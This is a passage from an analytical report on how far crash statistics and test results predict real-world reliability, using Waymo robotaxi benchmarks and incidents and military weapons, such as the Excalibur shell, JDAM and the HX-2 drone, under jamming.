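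Crash rates for robotaxis and human drivers also have to count the same thing. If two human drivers each cover 100 miles and then collide, that is one crash in 200 miles, but two crashed vehicles, or one per 100 miles. A robotaxi that is hit after 100 miles has the same rate of crashed vehicles, but it would look twice as dangerous if compared with one crash in 200 miles. Waymo therefore counts crashed vehicles for both, regardless of who was at fault.

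About 32 percent of injury crashes are never reported to the police, so Waymo scales up the human injury crash rate to account for them. The published percentages imply that Waymo's cars had about 183 injury crashes, compared with the roughly 1,024 predicted by the human benchmark. Without the scaling, the benchmark would predict about 700, and the reduction would be 74 percent instead of 82 percent. Waymo does not scale up the human rates for crashes with serious injuries or airbag deployments.

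The other adjustment gives more weight to the parts of each area where Waymo drives most, since crash rates are usually higher in dense districts. Waymo cannot do the same for the time of day, because the official mileage is an annual average. Late-night driving is more dangerous, so if robotaxis do more of it than other cars, the benchmark underestimates how often human drivers would crash at the same hours.

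### What outside researchers and critics say

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body, made its own comparison in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). The researchers read descriptions of 736 crashes involving several companies' cars between 2021 and 2024. They judged that a reasonable person would have reported 22 percent of them to the police, counting doubtful cases. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, 68 percent fewer per mile than human drivers in the same areas (95 percent confidence interval: 60 to 75 percent fewer). For crashes with injuries, the reduction was 81 percent.

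The two benchmarks differ most in San Francisco. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles. Teoh and colleagues found 1.27 for the whole urban area, without correcting for unreported crashes. That correction would raise their figure only to about 1.9, so most of the gap probably comes from Waymo's weighting towards riskier districts. In Phoenix, the same correction makes the two figures almost identical. Waymo's cars had 76 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers in San Francisco on Teoh and colleagues' benchmark and 90 percent fewer on Waymo's, so the choice of benchmark considerably changes the size of the advantage.

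Waymo's advantage in injuries comes partly from crashes in which its car was empty. Nobody was inside the Waymo in 31 of the 64 crashes, and 25 of those 31 damaged only property, compared with 18 of the 33 crashes with people inside. Waymo replies that its airbags inflate whether or not anyone is on board, and that crashes with inflated airbags fell about as much as injuries did.

Waymo's 64 driverless crashes are enough to establish a large difference from the human crash rate, but too few to settle smaller questions. Waymo's rate of collisions with cyclists, for example, was 19 percent higher than the human rate, but that figure rests on three crashes, and the interval runs from 62 percent lower to 3.7 times as high. Jalopnik's *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint Real* objected that 89 crashes, Waymo's total with and without test drivers, are too few to compare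 with more than 24 million human ones. The large human sample doesn't weaken the comparison, because it makes the human rate very precise and leaves nearly all the remaining uncertainty in Waymo's driverless crashes.

The average for human drivers includes drunk, distracted and aggressive ones, so a driverless car can beat it without driving as well as a careful person. Teoh and colleagues make this point and warn that their result may not apply to other companies or to places where Waymo does not yet operate.

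Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviewed 78 Waymo crashes from August 2025 to March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 72 of them, another road user ran into the Waymo, 48 times from behind. The review relied on Waymo's own reports, but the pattern is plausible and helps explain why the company's advantage over human drivers is smallest for rear-end crashes.

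### Three serious crashes

The 95 percent figure compares about three serious crashes with the 58 expected from the benchmark. The rates for each city imply that two were in San Francisco and one was in Phoenix. If such crashes happen independently and at a constant rate, a count of three is consistent with a long-run average between 0.6 and 8.8 over the same distance. The true reduction is therefore probably between 85 and 99 percent.

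This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have had far fewer serious crashes than human drivers on city streets. The exact percentage is much less reliable. It was 94 in the previous update, which ran to the end of March, and rose because the predicted number went from 50 to 58 while the actual number apparently stayed at three. Waymo needs a police report before it counts an injury as serious, and it lists a crash as "unknown" until the report arrives. If three of these unknown crashes turned out to be serious, the reduction would fall to 90 percent.

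The interval also assumes that crashes are independent, which is doubtful for cars that run the same software in the same weather. If one storm caused five serious crashes in an evening, the count would rise to eight and the reduction would fall to 86 percent.

Waymo does not publish a separate result for fatal crashes, because it says it has too few miles for statistical significance. A rough calculation shows how close it is. Teoh and colleagues counted 4,895 human-driven vehicles in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, 271.3 million miles would produce about six. Waymo's serious crashes include fatal ones, so its own total is at most three, unless some of the unknown cases were fatal. What the record proves depends on how many of the three were:

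| Fatal crashes among the three | 95 percent upper limit, per 100 million miles |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 2.9 |

With no more than one fatal crash, the upper limit on Waymo's fatal-crash rate is below the human rate of 2.2. With two or three, the data would not rule out Waymo's cars being in fatal crashes as often as human drivers. This comparison is rough because the human rate comes from earlier years and lacks Waymo's weighting by district. The fleet passed Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles in July 2026, but that distance is enough only if nobody has died.

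The 271.3 million miles include driving by every software release since Waymo's first driverless trips, so the limit describes an average release rather than the current one. Waymo has also replayed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. These results support a low death rate, provided the simulator is realistic.

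### Carrying the record to Atlanta

Atlanta is a small test of whether the record in some cities predicts performance in another. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) gave the first Atlanta results in June, and by the end of that month the company's cars had driven 8.6 million miles there. In the four older areas, the cars had about 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. At that rate, Atlanta would have had 5.8 injury crashes, and it had about seven. The same calculation predicts 2.6 crashes in which an airbag deployed, and two occurred.

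Assuming that Atlanta would be like the other cities would therefore have produced a good forecast. Waymo's injury rate ranges only from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, while the human benchmark varies more than threefold between areas. Carol Flannagan, a professor at the University of Michigan's transportation research institute, says in Waymo's post that this consistency strengthens the conclusions.

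It is too early to say the same of serious crashes. The hub lists a 100 percent reduction in Atlanta, where the benchmark predicts 1.9 serious crashes and none occurred. But cars no better than human drivers would have a 15 percent chance of the same result.

The forecast also concerns ordinary conditions. None of the cities in the comparison gets much snow. Waymo opened in Denver in September 2026, and two months later it was still testing its cars in winter conditions, according to the Los Angeles Times. The average also hides difficult conditions in Atlanta. On 20 May, during the period these figures cover, a Waymo repeatedly drove a newspaper reporter through flooded streets and then left her stranded. Nothing hit the car, so a count of crashes would not include the ride.

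### The queue behind the San Francisco blackout

Crash tables also omit most of what happened in the San Francisco blackout of 20 December 2025, when Waymo's remote assistants fell behind on requests and cars stopped in traffic. KTVU's *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather* describes videos of cars stopped in the middle of intersections while other drivers drove around them.

A toy calculation shows how suddenly this can happen. (All the numbers are invented.) Suppose 20 assistants each need 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can answer 40 a minute. In a small outage, 30 requests arrive each minute, and cars wait a few seconds at most. In a large one, 60 arrive. The queue then grows by 20 a minute, and after 15 minutes it contains 300 cars. The next car to join has to wait

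300/40 = 7.5 minutes.

Requests have only doubled, but the wait has grown from seconds to minutes. Even if requests drop back to 30 a minute, the assistants need half an hour to clear the queue, because it shrinks by only ten a minute. In real traffic, delays can also lead to more requests, because a stopped car may block others that then need help too.

In this example, a hundred small outages would have gone well, so a failure rate based on them would be close to zero. An engineer could have predicted the breakdown by multiplying the number of assistants by their speed and comparing the result with the demand during a city-wide outage. As with the Patriot's clock, measuring the mechanism is more useful here than counting past failures.

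Waymo responded mainly by reducing the number of requests. It began sending its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark signals more decisively. In the toy example, halving the requests removes the queue, whereas adding five assistants would only slow its growth. The drawback is that the cars now cross more intersections without the confirmations that Waymo had introduced out of caution.

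An average hides this kind of common-cause failure even when every stop is recorded. If each of 800 cars is stuck 1 percent of the time, independently of the others, about eight are stuck at any moment, and 30 are almost never stuck at once. If all 800 are stuck together 1 percent of the time, the average is the same, but they block the city's streets for a total of more than three days a year.

Other fleets have the same exposure. Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026) reports that at least a hundred robotaxis from the Chinese company Baidu stopped abruptly in traffic in one city in April 2026.

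### Floods

An empty Waymo car drove into floodwater in San Antonio on 20 April 2026 and ended up in Salado Creek, according to AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026). Nobody was hurt. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. As an interim fix, it had limited where and when they could drive on the day of the incident, and it told NHTSA that it was still developing a final remedy.

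Such restrictions lower the share of trips that encounter a flooded road, but not the chance that a car fails on one. Their effect depends on how well Waymo can predict where water will collect. A month later, several cars encountered floodwater in Atlanta, and one stalled with the water near its headlights. Waymo had written the restrictions for fast roads, and it is unclear whether they applied to the Atlanta streets. Waymo then paused service in six cities.

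On 18 November 2026, San Francisco had 58.7 millimetres of rain, the most for that date since 1918. Waymo had been watching the storm for hours and had already reduced the number of cars on the road, according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026). At least five still got stuck in flooded streets before the company suspended its Bay Area service at about 11 am. One passenger waited half an hour at a flooded intersection until staff moved the car remotely.

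The crash record is little help in judging how well the cars perform in rain. Two of the 64 crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted were on wet roads, but nobody has published how many miles the cars drove on wet roads, so it's impossible to tell whether two is low.

### Construction zones

Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025. Its co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, said at the time that "the edge cases are different" on freeways (Baron, *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*). Driving on city streets gives a system almost no experience with closed freeway lanes.

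According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a Waymo in Phoenix drove past a ramp-closure sign into a construction zone on 11 April 2026, and five more did so on 19 April. Waymo restricted its freeway driving until it had improved how the cars learn of planned closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones into closed lanes. In some cases the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, and in others it had prioritised avoiding a different hazard. Waymo took its cars off freeways again. In June it decided to recall 3,871 vehicles, and on 25 June it resumed freeway driving with new software.

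These 13 entries happened on only three days, so they are far from independent. Over the first 27 weeks of freeway service, there was one such day about every nine weeks.

That makes it hard to tell whether a repair has worked. On 5 November, 19 weeks after the cars returned, three of them drove into a closed construction zone on US 101. Even if none had done so in between, that would have been weak evidence that the new software worked. If the software had fixed nothing and such days kept coming at random about once every nine weeks, the chance of 19 weeks without one would still have been 12 percent.

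The next day, another Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic. Kelety's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026) reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, and that Waymo then stopped its freeway rides everywhere. Waymo said the construction-zone entries had caused no injuries or collisions, but the department called the cars an imminent hazard because people work in those zones. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026) adds that the department acted partly because the failures had returned after Waymo's corrections in the spring.

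None of this affects the 95 percent figure, since the comparison covers only city streets.

### School buses

The comparison covers driving around school buses, but failures there barely affect its result. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) lists 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. In one, the car stopped briefly and then set off while a student was crossing the street. Suppose, for illustration, that one violation in 1,000 injures a child. The 25 violations would then add 0.025 to the expected number of injuries, an increase too small to detect in a total of about 183 injury crashes.

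Incidents also continued after the recall. Waymo had installed the new software in every affected car by 17 November 2025, but a year later NHTSA opened an inquiry into the repair because most of the known incidents had happened after that date. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026, though its cars would have met few school buses for part of that period because schools close for much of the summer.

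In at least one case, a driverless car passed a stopped school bus because of a human error. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin stopped for a bus that was loading children. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus while it was stopped.

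The human assistants were too slow in the blackout, and this case shows they can also be wrong. A reliability estimate for the software alone would miss both failures, because the system that drives on public roads includes the people who respond to the software's requests for help. The bus happened to have cameras that film passing traffic. Where buses have none, the same mistake could easily go unrecorded.

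### Injury risk and loss of service

A blocked street and a car driving towards children call for different remedies, and a low crash rate is evidence about only one of them. The incidents divide roughly as follows:

| Incident | Reported harm | Mainly bears on |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco blackout, December 2025 | Cars blocked streets | Loss of service |
| Bay Area storm, November 2026 | At least five cars stranded | Loss of service |
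| San Antonio flood, April 2026 | Water carried off an empty car | Injury risk |
| Freeway construction zones, 2026 | No injuries or collisions in the November entries | Injury risk |
| School buses, from September 2025 | No collisions reported | Injury risk |
| Child struck near a school in Santa Monica, January 2026 | Minor injuries | Injury risk |
| Car stopped on US 101, October 2025 | Two people with back pain | Both |

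Only the last two involved a reported injury. A separate NTSB report describes how a Waymo travelling at 17 mph in Santa Monica braked but still hit a student, who was able to walk to the kerb. The safety hub counts events of this kind.

The crash on US 101 shows how a stopped car can injure people. A routing error sent a Waymo that wasn't approved for freeways onto the road near the Golden Gate Bridge, where it stopped in the right-hand lane just past an entrance ramp. Drivers went around it safely for more than two minutes, until an SUV trying to do the same collided with a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Understanding AI's account mentions no contact with the Waymo, and the hub's comparison excludes crashes in which nothing touched the company's car. Waymo has a fair reason for this rule, since police records don't count untouched human-driven cars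 either, but the comparison can leave out injuries that a stalled robotaxi helps cause.

Stalled cars can also delay help for people who are already hurt. HeadTopics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix as New Crash Involving Child Raises* (2026), a news aggregator's summary, says that stalled cars held up one emergency vehicle for 40 minutes during the blackout. If that is right, a patient's death from such a delay would result from lost service, and crash tables would not include it.

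### Other operators and takeover counts

Waymo is the only US operator whose crash rate outsiders can calculate. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that the others don't publish comparable mileage. Teoh and colleagues found 50 crashes serious enough for a police report involving cars from Cruise, a former competitor, and ten involving cars from Amazon's Zoox. Without mileage, these counts don't show which company's cars crashed at a higher rate.

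The researchers could compare only the mix of crashes, which doesn't show how often either company's cars crashed. Among crashes in driverless operation, they judged that the company's own car was or may have been the main contributor in nine of Cruise's 41 and ten of Waymo's 64. That difference is small enough to be chance. Cruise ended driverless operation in October 2023, the month one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Waymo's record is no evidence about a competitor like Cruise, because the competitor's software may have none of the strengths of Waymo's.

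Before companies removed the human driver, outsiders often judged progress by how many miles a car covered between disengagements, or takeovers by the test driver. This figure was public and easy to compare, but it depends heavily on the test driver. Suppose a car makes ten odd movements in 1,000 miles, one of which would end in a crash. A nervous driver takes over ten times and a relaxed one twice, so the same car scores 100 miles per disengagement with the first and 500 with the second. If the relaxed driver doesn't take over during the dangerous movement, the car crashes despite its better score. A company could also improve its score by testing on quieter roads.

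When a driver takes over from the car, nobody sees what would have happened otherwise, as is also the case when a safety monitor makes a car brake. Takeover counts also include only problems the driver notices in time, so they are least informative about sudden failures.

Driverless taxis have no human driver to take over, so the nearest equivalent to a takeover is a request for remote help. Counting these requests would have flaws similar to those of counting takeovers. Waymo's cars needed fewer confirmations at dark traffic signals once the company let them decide more for themselves, so the drop in requests doesn't show that their decisions improved. In Austin, the car correctly requested help with a school bus, but the answer it received caused the failure.

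## Military tests compared with combat

A guided weapon may go straight from years in storage into a war, so armies have to judge it mainly by tests, whereas a taxi fleet gathers evidence every day on the streets where it operates. Armies can seldom compare their tests with combat against a capable opponent, but the war in Ukraine has made some comparisons possible.

### Developmental and operational tests

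The US Defense Department tests its major systems in two stages. In developmental tests, which can last years, engineers look for faults and correct them. The operators are often specialists who know the test script in advance. An operational test follows, usually lasting a few months, in which ordinary soldiers operate and maintain the complete system in conditions as close to real use as safety and other limits allow. The result helps the department decide whether to begin full production.

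*Reliability Growth* (National Research Council, 2015) reports that systems tend to look considerably less reliable in operational tests than in developmental tests. It compared the two results for 44 large Army systems from 1995 to 2004 and concluded that developmental tests often overestimate reliability. The Defense Department estimates that 41 percent of operational tests of its largest programmes met their reliability requirements between 1985 and 1990, but only 20 percent did between 1996 and 2000. Half of the 52 systems that its test office evaluated between 2006 and 2011 fell short, and the department cancelled none of them.

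These percentages depend heavily on which systems the analysts count. According to another figure the panel quotes, only 30 percent of 170 systems since 1985 failed to demonstrate the required reliability, which is hard to reconcile with the other percentages. The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) later found that about half of systems met their requirements and that this share had been steady over time.

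The National Research Council panel attributes the gap to the conditions of developmental tests, in which highly trained people operate the equipment and know what will happen next, there is often no enemy trying to interfere, and computer models stand in for parts of the system. Paul Ellner, an Army reliability analyst, gave the panel the example of a vehicle with a turret. In the developmental test, the vehicle stood still, ran on external power and had the contractor's technicians as its crew. The turret accounted for 8 percent of the failure rate. When analysts reweighted the results to match the planned pattern of use, its share rose to 23.9 percent. In the operational test, soldiers drove the vehicles on their own power, and the turret's share was 60.4 percent.

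As ratios, these shares are about 9 turret failures for every 100 failures elsewhere in the vehicle in the developmental test, 31 after reweighting, and 153 in the operational test. Reweighting corrects the *p*ᵢ in the formula *Q* = Σ *p*ᵢ × *q*ᵢ, and it raised the turret's figure 3.6-fold. The remaining increase, almost fivefold, came from conditions the developmental test did not contain. Reweighting cannot correct for these, because results from a parked vehicle do not show how often the turret fails when the vehicle is moving.

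Some of the gap may come from how failures are counted and which systems are selected, rather than from realism. The department does not require both kinds of test to count failures in the same way. It also tends to advance systems that do well in developmental tests. Some of those good results are due to luck, so results in the next test would be worse on average even under identical conditions.

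### The Excalibur shell

An operational test can include an enemy, but the testers have to guess what that enemy will do. Excalibur, an American 155-millimetre artillery shell, shows how much can depend on the guess. The gun crew programs the target's coordinates into the shell before firing. In flight, the shell works out its position from GPS signals and an inertial unit, which senses acceleration and rotation, and it steers towards the coordinates.

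The Excalibur shell has limited autonomy. It controls its own flight, but people choose the target and the shell cannot recognise what it is hitting. Its record is therefore good evidence about navigation under jamming, but little help in judging a weapon that has to recognise its target.

The US Army tested version Ib of the shell at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona in January and February 2014. The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, published the results in *Excalibur Increment 1b M982E1*. Reliability was 97 percent, against a requirement of 90 percent. DOT&E concluded that the shell also met the Army's accuracy requirement of 10 metres, with or without GPS jamming. The median miss was 2.0 metres for all shells and 3.7 metres for unjammed shells fired at a range of 32 kilometres.

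DOT&E's summary doesn't give the number of shots fired, which makes the 97 percent hard to interpret. If 1 of 33 shells failed, the true reliability could be as low as 86 percent at 95 percent confidence, which is below the requirement. If 3 of 100 failed, the lower limit would be 92 percent. A median also doesn't show how far the worst half of the shells missed.

In May 2024, The Washington Post described confidential Ukrainian assessments of the same type of shell in combat. In early 2023, more than 50 percent of Excalibur shells hit their targets. Over the next several months the hit rate fell below 10 percent, which Ukraine's military attributed to Russian GPS jamming.

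Comparing 97 percent with 10 percent exaggerates the change because reliability and hit rate are different measures. DOT&E reported reliability separately from accuracy, and a shell that functions properly can still land in the wrong place. A hit in combat also requires correct coordinates and a target that has not moved. The Ukrainian hit rate may therefore have been well below 97 percent before jamming had much effect. Its fall from above 50 percent to below 10 percent is more informative because the same army was counting the same thing.

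The shells may also have been different. The Yuma results are for version Ib, and American troops had used the earlier versions Ia-1 and Ia-2 in Iraq and Afghanistan. The Washington Post does not identify the version Ukraine fired.

The low figure is also uncertain because the Ukrainian assessment relied on people seeing where shells landed. According to the assessment, troops fired far fewer shells in the later months and did not see where many of them landed. In a hypothetical case where troops fired 40 shells, saw 20 land and counted one hit, the observed rate would be 5 percent, but the true rate could be anywhere from 2.5 percent, if every unseen shell missed, to 52.5 percent, if every one hit. The unseen shells are unlikely to have done so much better than the others, but crews may have fired them at different targets, such as distant ones that were harder to watch.

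Jamming may not fully explain the decline. Guided shells from other Western countries, including some that do not use GPS, also became less effective for unclear reasons. Ukrainian gunners had also largely stopped using Excalibur because each shot needed time-consuming calculations and programming. Still, Ukrainian officials said the United States had stopped supplying Excalibur because so many shells failed, which is hard to explain if the decline only reflected poor records. The New York Times described the same pattern, but it had been shown one of the Ukrainian reports, so its account is not separate evidence.

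The test at Yuma could have been sound and still have predicted combat badly. Its result "with jamming" applies only to the jammers used there, and DOT&E's summary does not give their number, power or position. RUSI's *Jamming JDAM*, a commentary from a British defence institute, explains why those details matter. GPS signals are extremely weak when they reach the ground. By its rough calculation, the signal from one type of Russian jammer is still more than ten million times as strong 30 kilometres away. A good receiver can ignore signals from the jammer's direction and use satellites elsewhere in the sky, but this becomes harder when a second jammer transmits from another side. A shell that passes a test against one jammer has not been tested against two, and the changed-profile bound gives no reassurance about untested conditions.

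### Guided bombs and a changing opponent

The same Ukrainian assessments covered two American bombs whose hit rates changed differently over time. The Joint Direct Attack Munition, or JDAM, is a kit that adds fins, GPS and inertial guidance to an ordinary bomb. Ukraine surprised Russia when it began using the JDAM in February 2023, but within weeks jamming had reduced its success rate. The United States and the manufacturers delivered an improved version in May. Russian forces then stepped up their countermeasures over the summer, and the hit rate reached a low in July. Still, the rate was above 60 percent for much of the year.

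The largest misses suggest that losing GPS was not the only problem. RUSI puts the JDAM's accuracy at about 5 metres with GPS and 30 metres on inertial guidance alone, but in the weeks after the first drop, the bombs missed by between 20 metres and about 1.2 kilometres. Inertial guidance should have kept the error far below a kilometre if the bomb had an accurate position at release. Russian jammers also disrupted aircraft navigation, so the aircraft may have given some bombs an inaccurate position. False satellite signals are another possible cause.

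The second bomb, the GBU-39, hit its target nearly 90 percent of the time. The Ukrainian assessors thought its small size made it harder to detect and intercept. A small size would protect it from air defences, but does not explain why jamming had so little effect on its guidance. The bomb had been in use only since November 2023, and the last Ukrainian report dates from April 2024, so Russia had had at most about five months to respond by then. JDAM and Excalibur had also looked effective at first. One senior Ukrainian official expected Russia to learn to counter the weapons that were still working, and officials predicted that their effectiveness would fall sharply within a year.

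The GBU-39's success rate of almost 90 percent when launched from aircraft was a poor predictor of how a version launched from the ground by rocket would perform. The bomb was much the same, but its launch and flight were different, and Ukrainian officials said this version proved ineffective in trials in Ukraine. William LaPlante, then the Pentagon's head of acquisition, blamed jamming and tactical and logistical problems for the failure of an adapted weapon that outside experts identified as this one.

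When an opponent adapts, old successes become misleading, and a long record can hide the change. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an air force drops 300 bombs and 240 hit, a rate of 80 percent. The enemy then improves its jamming, and only six of the next 30 hit. The whole record now shows 246 hits in 330 drops, or 75 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 70 to 79 percent. That interval is narrow, but it combines drops from before and after the jamming improved. The last 30 drops alone give a rate of 20 percent, with an interval of 8 to 39 percent. A commander planning tomorrow's attack should prefer this estimate, even though it is much less precise, because it reflects the current jamming.

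Dropping the old data is also risky, because an army can reverse a decline in hit rate. The JDAM improvement in May was one attempt to do so. Ukrainian forces also used drones to destroy known jammers before firing guided rockets, which worked in some cases. Powerful jammers are easier to target this way because their signals reveal their positions. Hit rates therefore depend on what both sides did that week, and a bomb's hit rate can recover after a bad month without any change to its guidance.

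Weapons with several kinds of navigation are less vulnerable to any single countermeasure. Ukrainian officials say the British Storm Shadow cruise missile resists jamming better because it has two navigation methods besides GPS, one of which compares the ground below with a stored map. Russian air defences have still shot some down.

### Drones that steer the last stretch

Many of the small drones in Ukraine have less autonomy than Excalibur for most of their flight. A pilot steers by live video from the drone's camera, and a jammer that cuts the radio link near the target can make the drone miss. Engineers have responded by adding a module that takes over steering in the last part of the flight. The pilot finds and selects a target on the screen, and the drone's computer then tracks it in the camera image and flies towards it without the radio link.

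The best-known estimate of the benefit comes from *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published in 2025 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a US research institute. It reported that autonomous navigation raises the success rate of strikes from around 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent.

Target-recognition software may help drones hit targets protected by jammers because it can lock on before the drone enters the jammed area. Portable Russian jammers typically protect only 200 to 300 metres around a valuable target, while the software can lock on from an average of about a kilometre in combat. After lock-on, the drone also no longer depends on a tired pilot whose video may arrive two or three seconds late.

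The numbers have a much weaker basis. CSIS states that several interviewees from different Ukrainian military organisations and companies agreed on them, but gives no count of flights or hits. Some of these companies make or sell such systems. The interviewees' agreement adds little support if they were all repeating a widely known figure rather than drawing on separate records. CSIS describes the improvement as three to four times, though the percentages imply anything from 3.5 to 8 times. It also reports that highly skilled pilots succeed 30 to 50 percent of the time without the module. The success rate with the module is 1.4 to 2.7 times theirs.

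Guidance over the last stretch can help only drones that reach the area and find a target, which limits the overall success rate. If an army loses a third of its drones earlier, to launch failures, long-range jamming or bad weather, that rate cannot exceed 67 percent even with perfect guidance. For 75 percent of all drones to succeed, at least 75 percent must get far enough to lock on. This is possible, but the interviewees' estimate may cover only drones that got that far.

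"Success" is also loosely defined. CSIS says Ukrainian forces expect a strike to land within a "reasonable radius" of the aim point. The strike will probably hit a tank, but not necessarily where its armour is thin.

Even an accurate figure would become outdated, much as JDAM's did. Once drones no longer need the radio link, an opponent has less reason to jam it and more reason to fool the camera. CSIS reports that decoys and camouflage already confuse target recognition, and that Ukrainian engineers keep retraining their software on new battlefield images. The system therefore changes along with its conditions, so a record from the spring may not describe the software or decoys in use by autumn.

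A drone built to meet military requirements can still struggle in combat if those requirements were written for an earlier war. The American company Skydio designed its X2 reconnaissance drone to meet US military requirements from the early 2010s, which were written for places like Iraq and Afghanistan, where there was little or no jamming. The X2 used fixed radio frequencies and struggled in Ukraine in 2022. Skydio's staff visited the country more than 30 times while developing a replacement that resists jamming and can navigate without GPS.

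### The disputed record of the HX-2

The German company Helsing advertises that its HX-2 attack drone can operate under electronic warfare. In January 2026, Bloomberg reported on an internal German Defence Ministry presentation on the drone's performance with Ukraine's 14th Regiment. According to Espreso's *Ukraine suspends orders for Helsing's AI drones following battlefield test setbacks* (2026), which summarises the report, only 25 percent of the HX-2s launched successfully in frontline tests. Three people told Bloomberg that the launch catapult had mechanical problems. Others said that jamming cut the link between drones and their operators.

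Helsing disputed the launch figures. In a statement the same day, Helsing (2026) said that Ukraine had approved the drone for frontline use after the tests and that the unit that tested it had asked for over 1,000 more. The ministry's presentation is not an official finding. A spokeswoman told Bloomberg that the ministry's management had not reviewed or approved it, as Kyiv Post also reports.

Later accounts add more figures, several of them second-hand. Militarnyi's *WELT* summarises a German newspaper's report on a Ukrainian document. 24 Канал's *Секретний завод у Німеччині випускає ударні дрони зі штучним інтелектом для України* (2026) summarises an article in The New York Times. Rozouvan (2026), in *Growing Ukrainian demand for Helsing's HX-2 LT amid Starlink concerns*, quotes Helsing on a trial with the Portuguese armed forces.

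| Trial or use | Result | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Military tests in Germany, Britain and Kenya | Hit rate at or very close to 100% | Helsing |
| Frontline tests by the 14th Regiment | 25% launched | German presentation, via Espreso |
| Use in Ukraine | 5 hits in 14 | Ukrainian document, via Militarnyi |
| Combat missions, as of July 2026 | About 70% successful | Helsing, via 24 Канал |
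| Three-week trial in Portugal, autumn 2026, with satellite navigation jammed | 100% strike rate | Helsing, via Rozouvan |

The figures conflict less than they appear to, because a hit rate depends on which drones are counted. If three drones in four fail to launch and the rest all hit, the hit rate is 100 percent for drones in flight but 25 percent for drones taken to the front, which is the rate a soldier needs to know. None of the published accounts makes clear which drones the near-perfect rates include.

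Only the Ukrainian document includes a count, five hits in 14 attempts. If the attempts were independent, the 95 percent confidence interval for the long-run hit rate is 13 to 65 percent. That range is too wide to distinguish a poor weapon from a fairly good one, but it excludes a rate near 100 percent under those conditions. The document attributed most of the misses to problems such as unstable video and awkward touch controls, with Russian air defences playing little part. Helsing may have since corrected these problems. An industry source told Rozouvan that Ukrainian forces have flown thousands of HX-2 missions since October 2025, so the 14 attempts are a tiny and possibly early sample.

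The frontline tests are weak evidence about autonomy. According to the German presentation, the drones lacked the AI components for mid-flight guidance, final-approach guidance and finding targets by camera. Launch failures, such as a jammed catapult, also don't show whether software can track a tank. If the presentation is right, the tests cannot refute CSIS's estimate for drones with final-approach guidance, but they do show how a fault at launch can make that guidance irrelevant.

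The German army held its own live-fire trials in November 2026. *German attack drones pass live-fire tests, with first deliveries planned this year* (Höller, 2026) reports that the HX-2 and a competitor, Stark's Virtus, both passed, but the procurement office did not disclose the number of shots or the success rates. The trials covered only the approach to the target and the effect of the warhead, so they cannot show whether the complaints about launching were justified.

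### Heat, hills and batteries

Exercises in the United States have exposed similar problems, even without Russian jamming. Stockman's *Drones are key to winning wars now. The U.S. makes hardly any* describes a four-day trial in Alaska in 2025, where manufacturers launched prototypes at targets they had programmed the drones to recognise, while soldiers tried to stop them electronically. One drone dived at its target but missed by about 80 feet, another fell at launch, and a third flew into a mountain. The organisers were testing the prototypes to improve them, so these failures cannot be used to estimate how finished drones would perform.

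In July 2026, the US Army held a ten-day exercise called Project Convergence Capstone 6 at Fort Irwin, in California's Mojave Desert. Minval Politika's *Стало известно о провале армии США в тестировании военных технологий с ИИ* summarises an account that The Wall Street Journal published in October. The temperature came close to 43 °C. Servers overheated, and batteries ran down and would not recharge. Soldiers soaked T-shirts in ice water and wrapped them around antennas. The heat forced the crew of an Anduril drone to land it early. Gusts carried other drones behind rocky ridges, where they lost contact with their operators.

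Heat can lead to common-cause failures, because at 43 °C every battery in a unit is hot at once, including the spares. A reliability figure measured in mild weather would overstate how many drones a commander could launch together in that heat.

The soldiers flew at set times and used no more than half of the drones' maximum flight time, to save power and avoid losing aircraft. Because few flights were long, a log of them would contain few failures late in a flight and give little information about reliability on longer flights. According to Fakti.bg's account of the *WSJ* report, airspace restrictions also shortened some flights. In a war those restrictions might disappear, and drones would then fly longer than they had in the exercise.

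None of these accounts gives the number of flights or failures at Fort Irwin, so outsiders cannot calculate a failure rate from the exercise. It is better evidence of which conditions to test. The weather was ordinary for a desert in July, and the United States has fought several wars in such heat. AI tools greatly sped up intelligence analysis and target selection during the exercise, according to one of these accounts. The drones were not fully autonomous, so their problems reflect batteries, radio links and airframes more than machine judgement.

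### The Patriot in 2003

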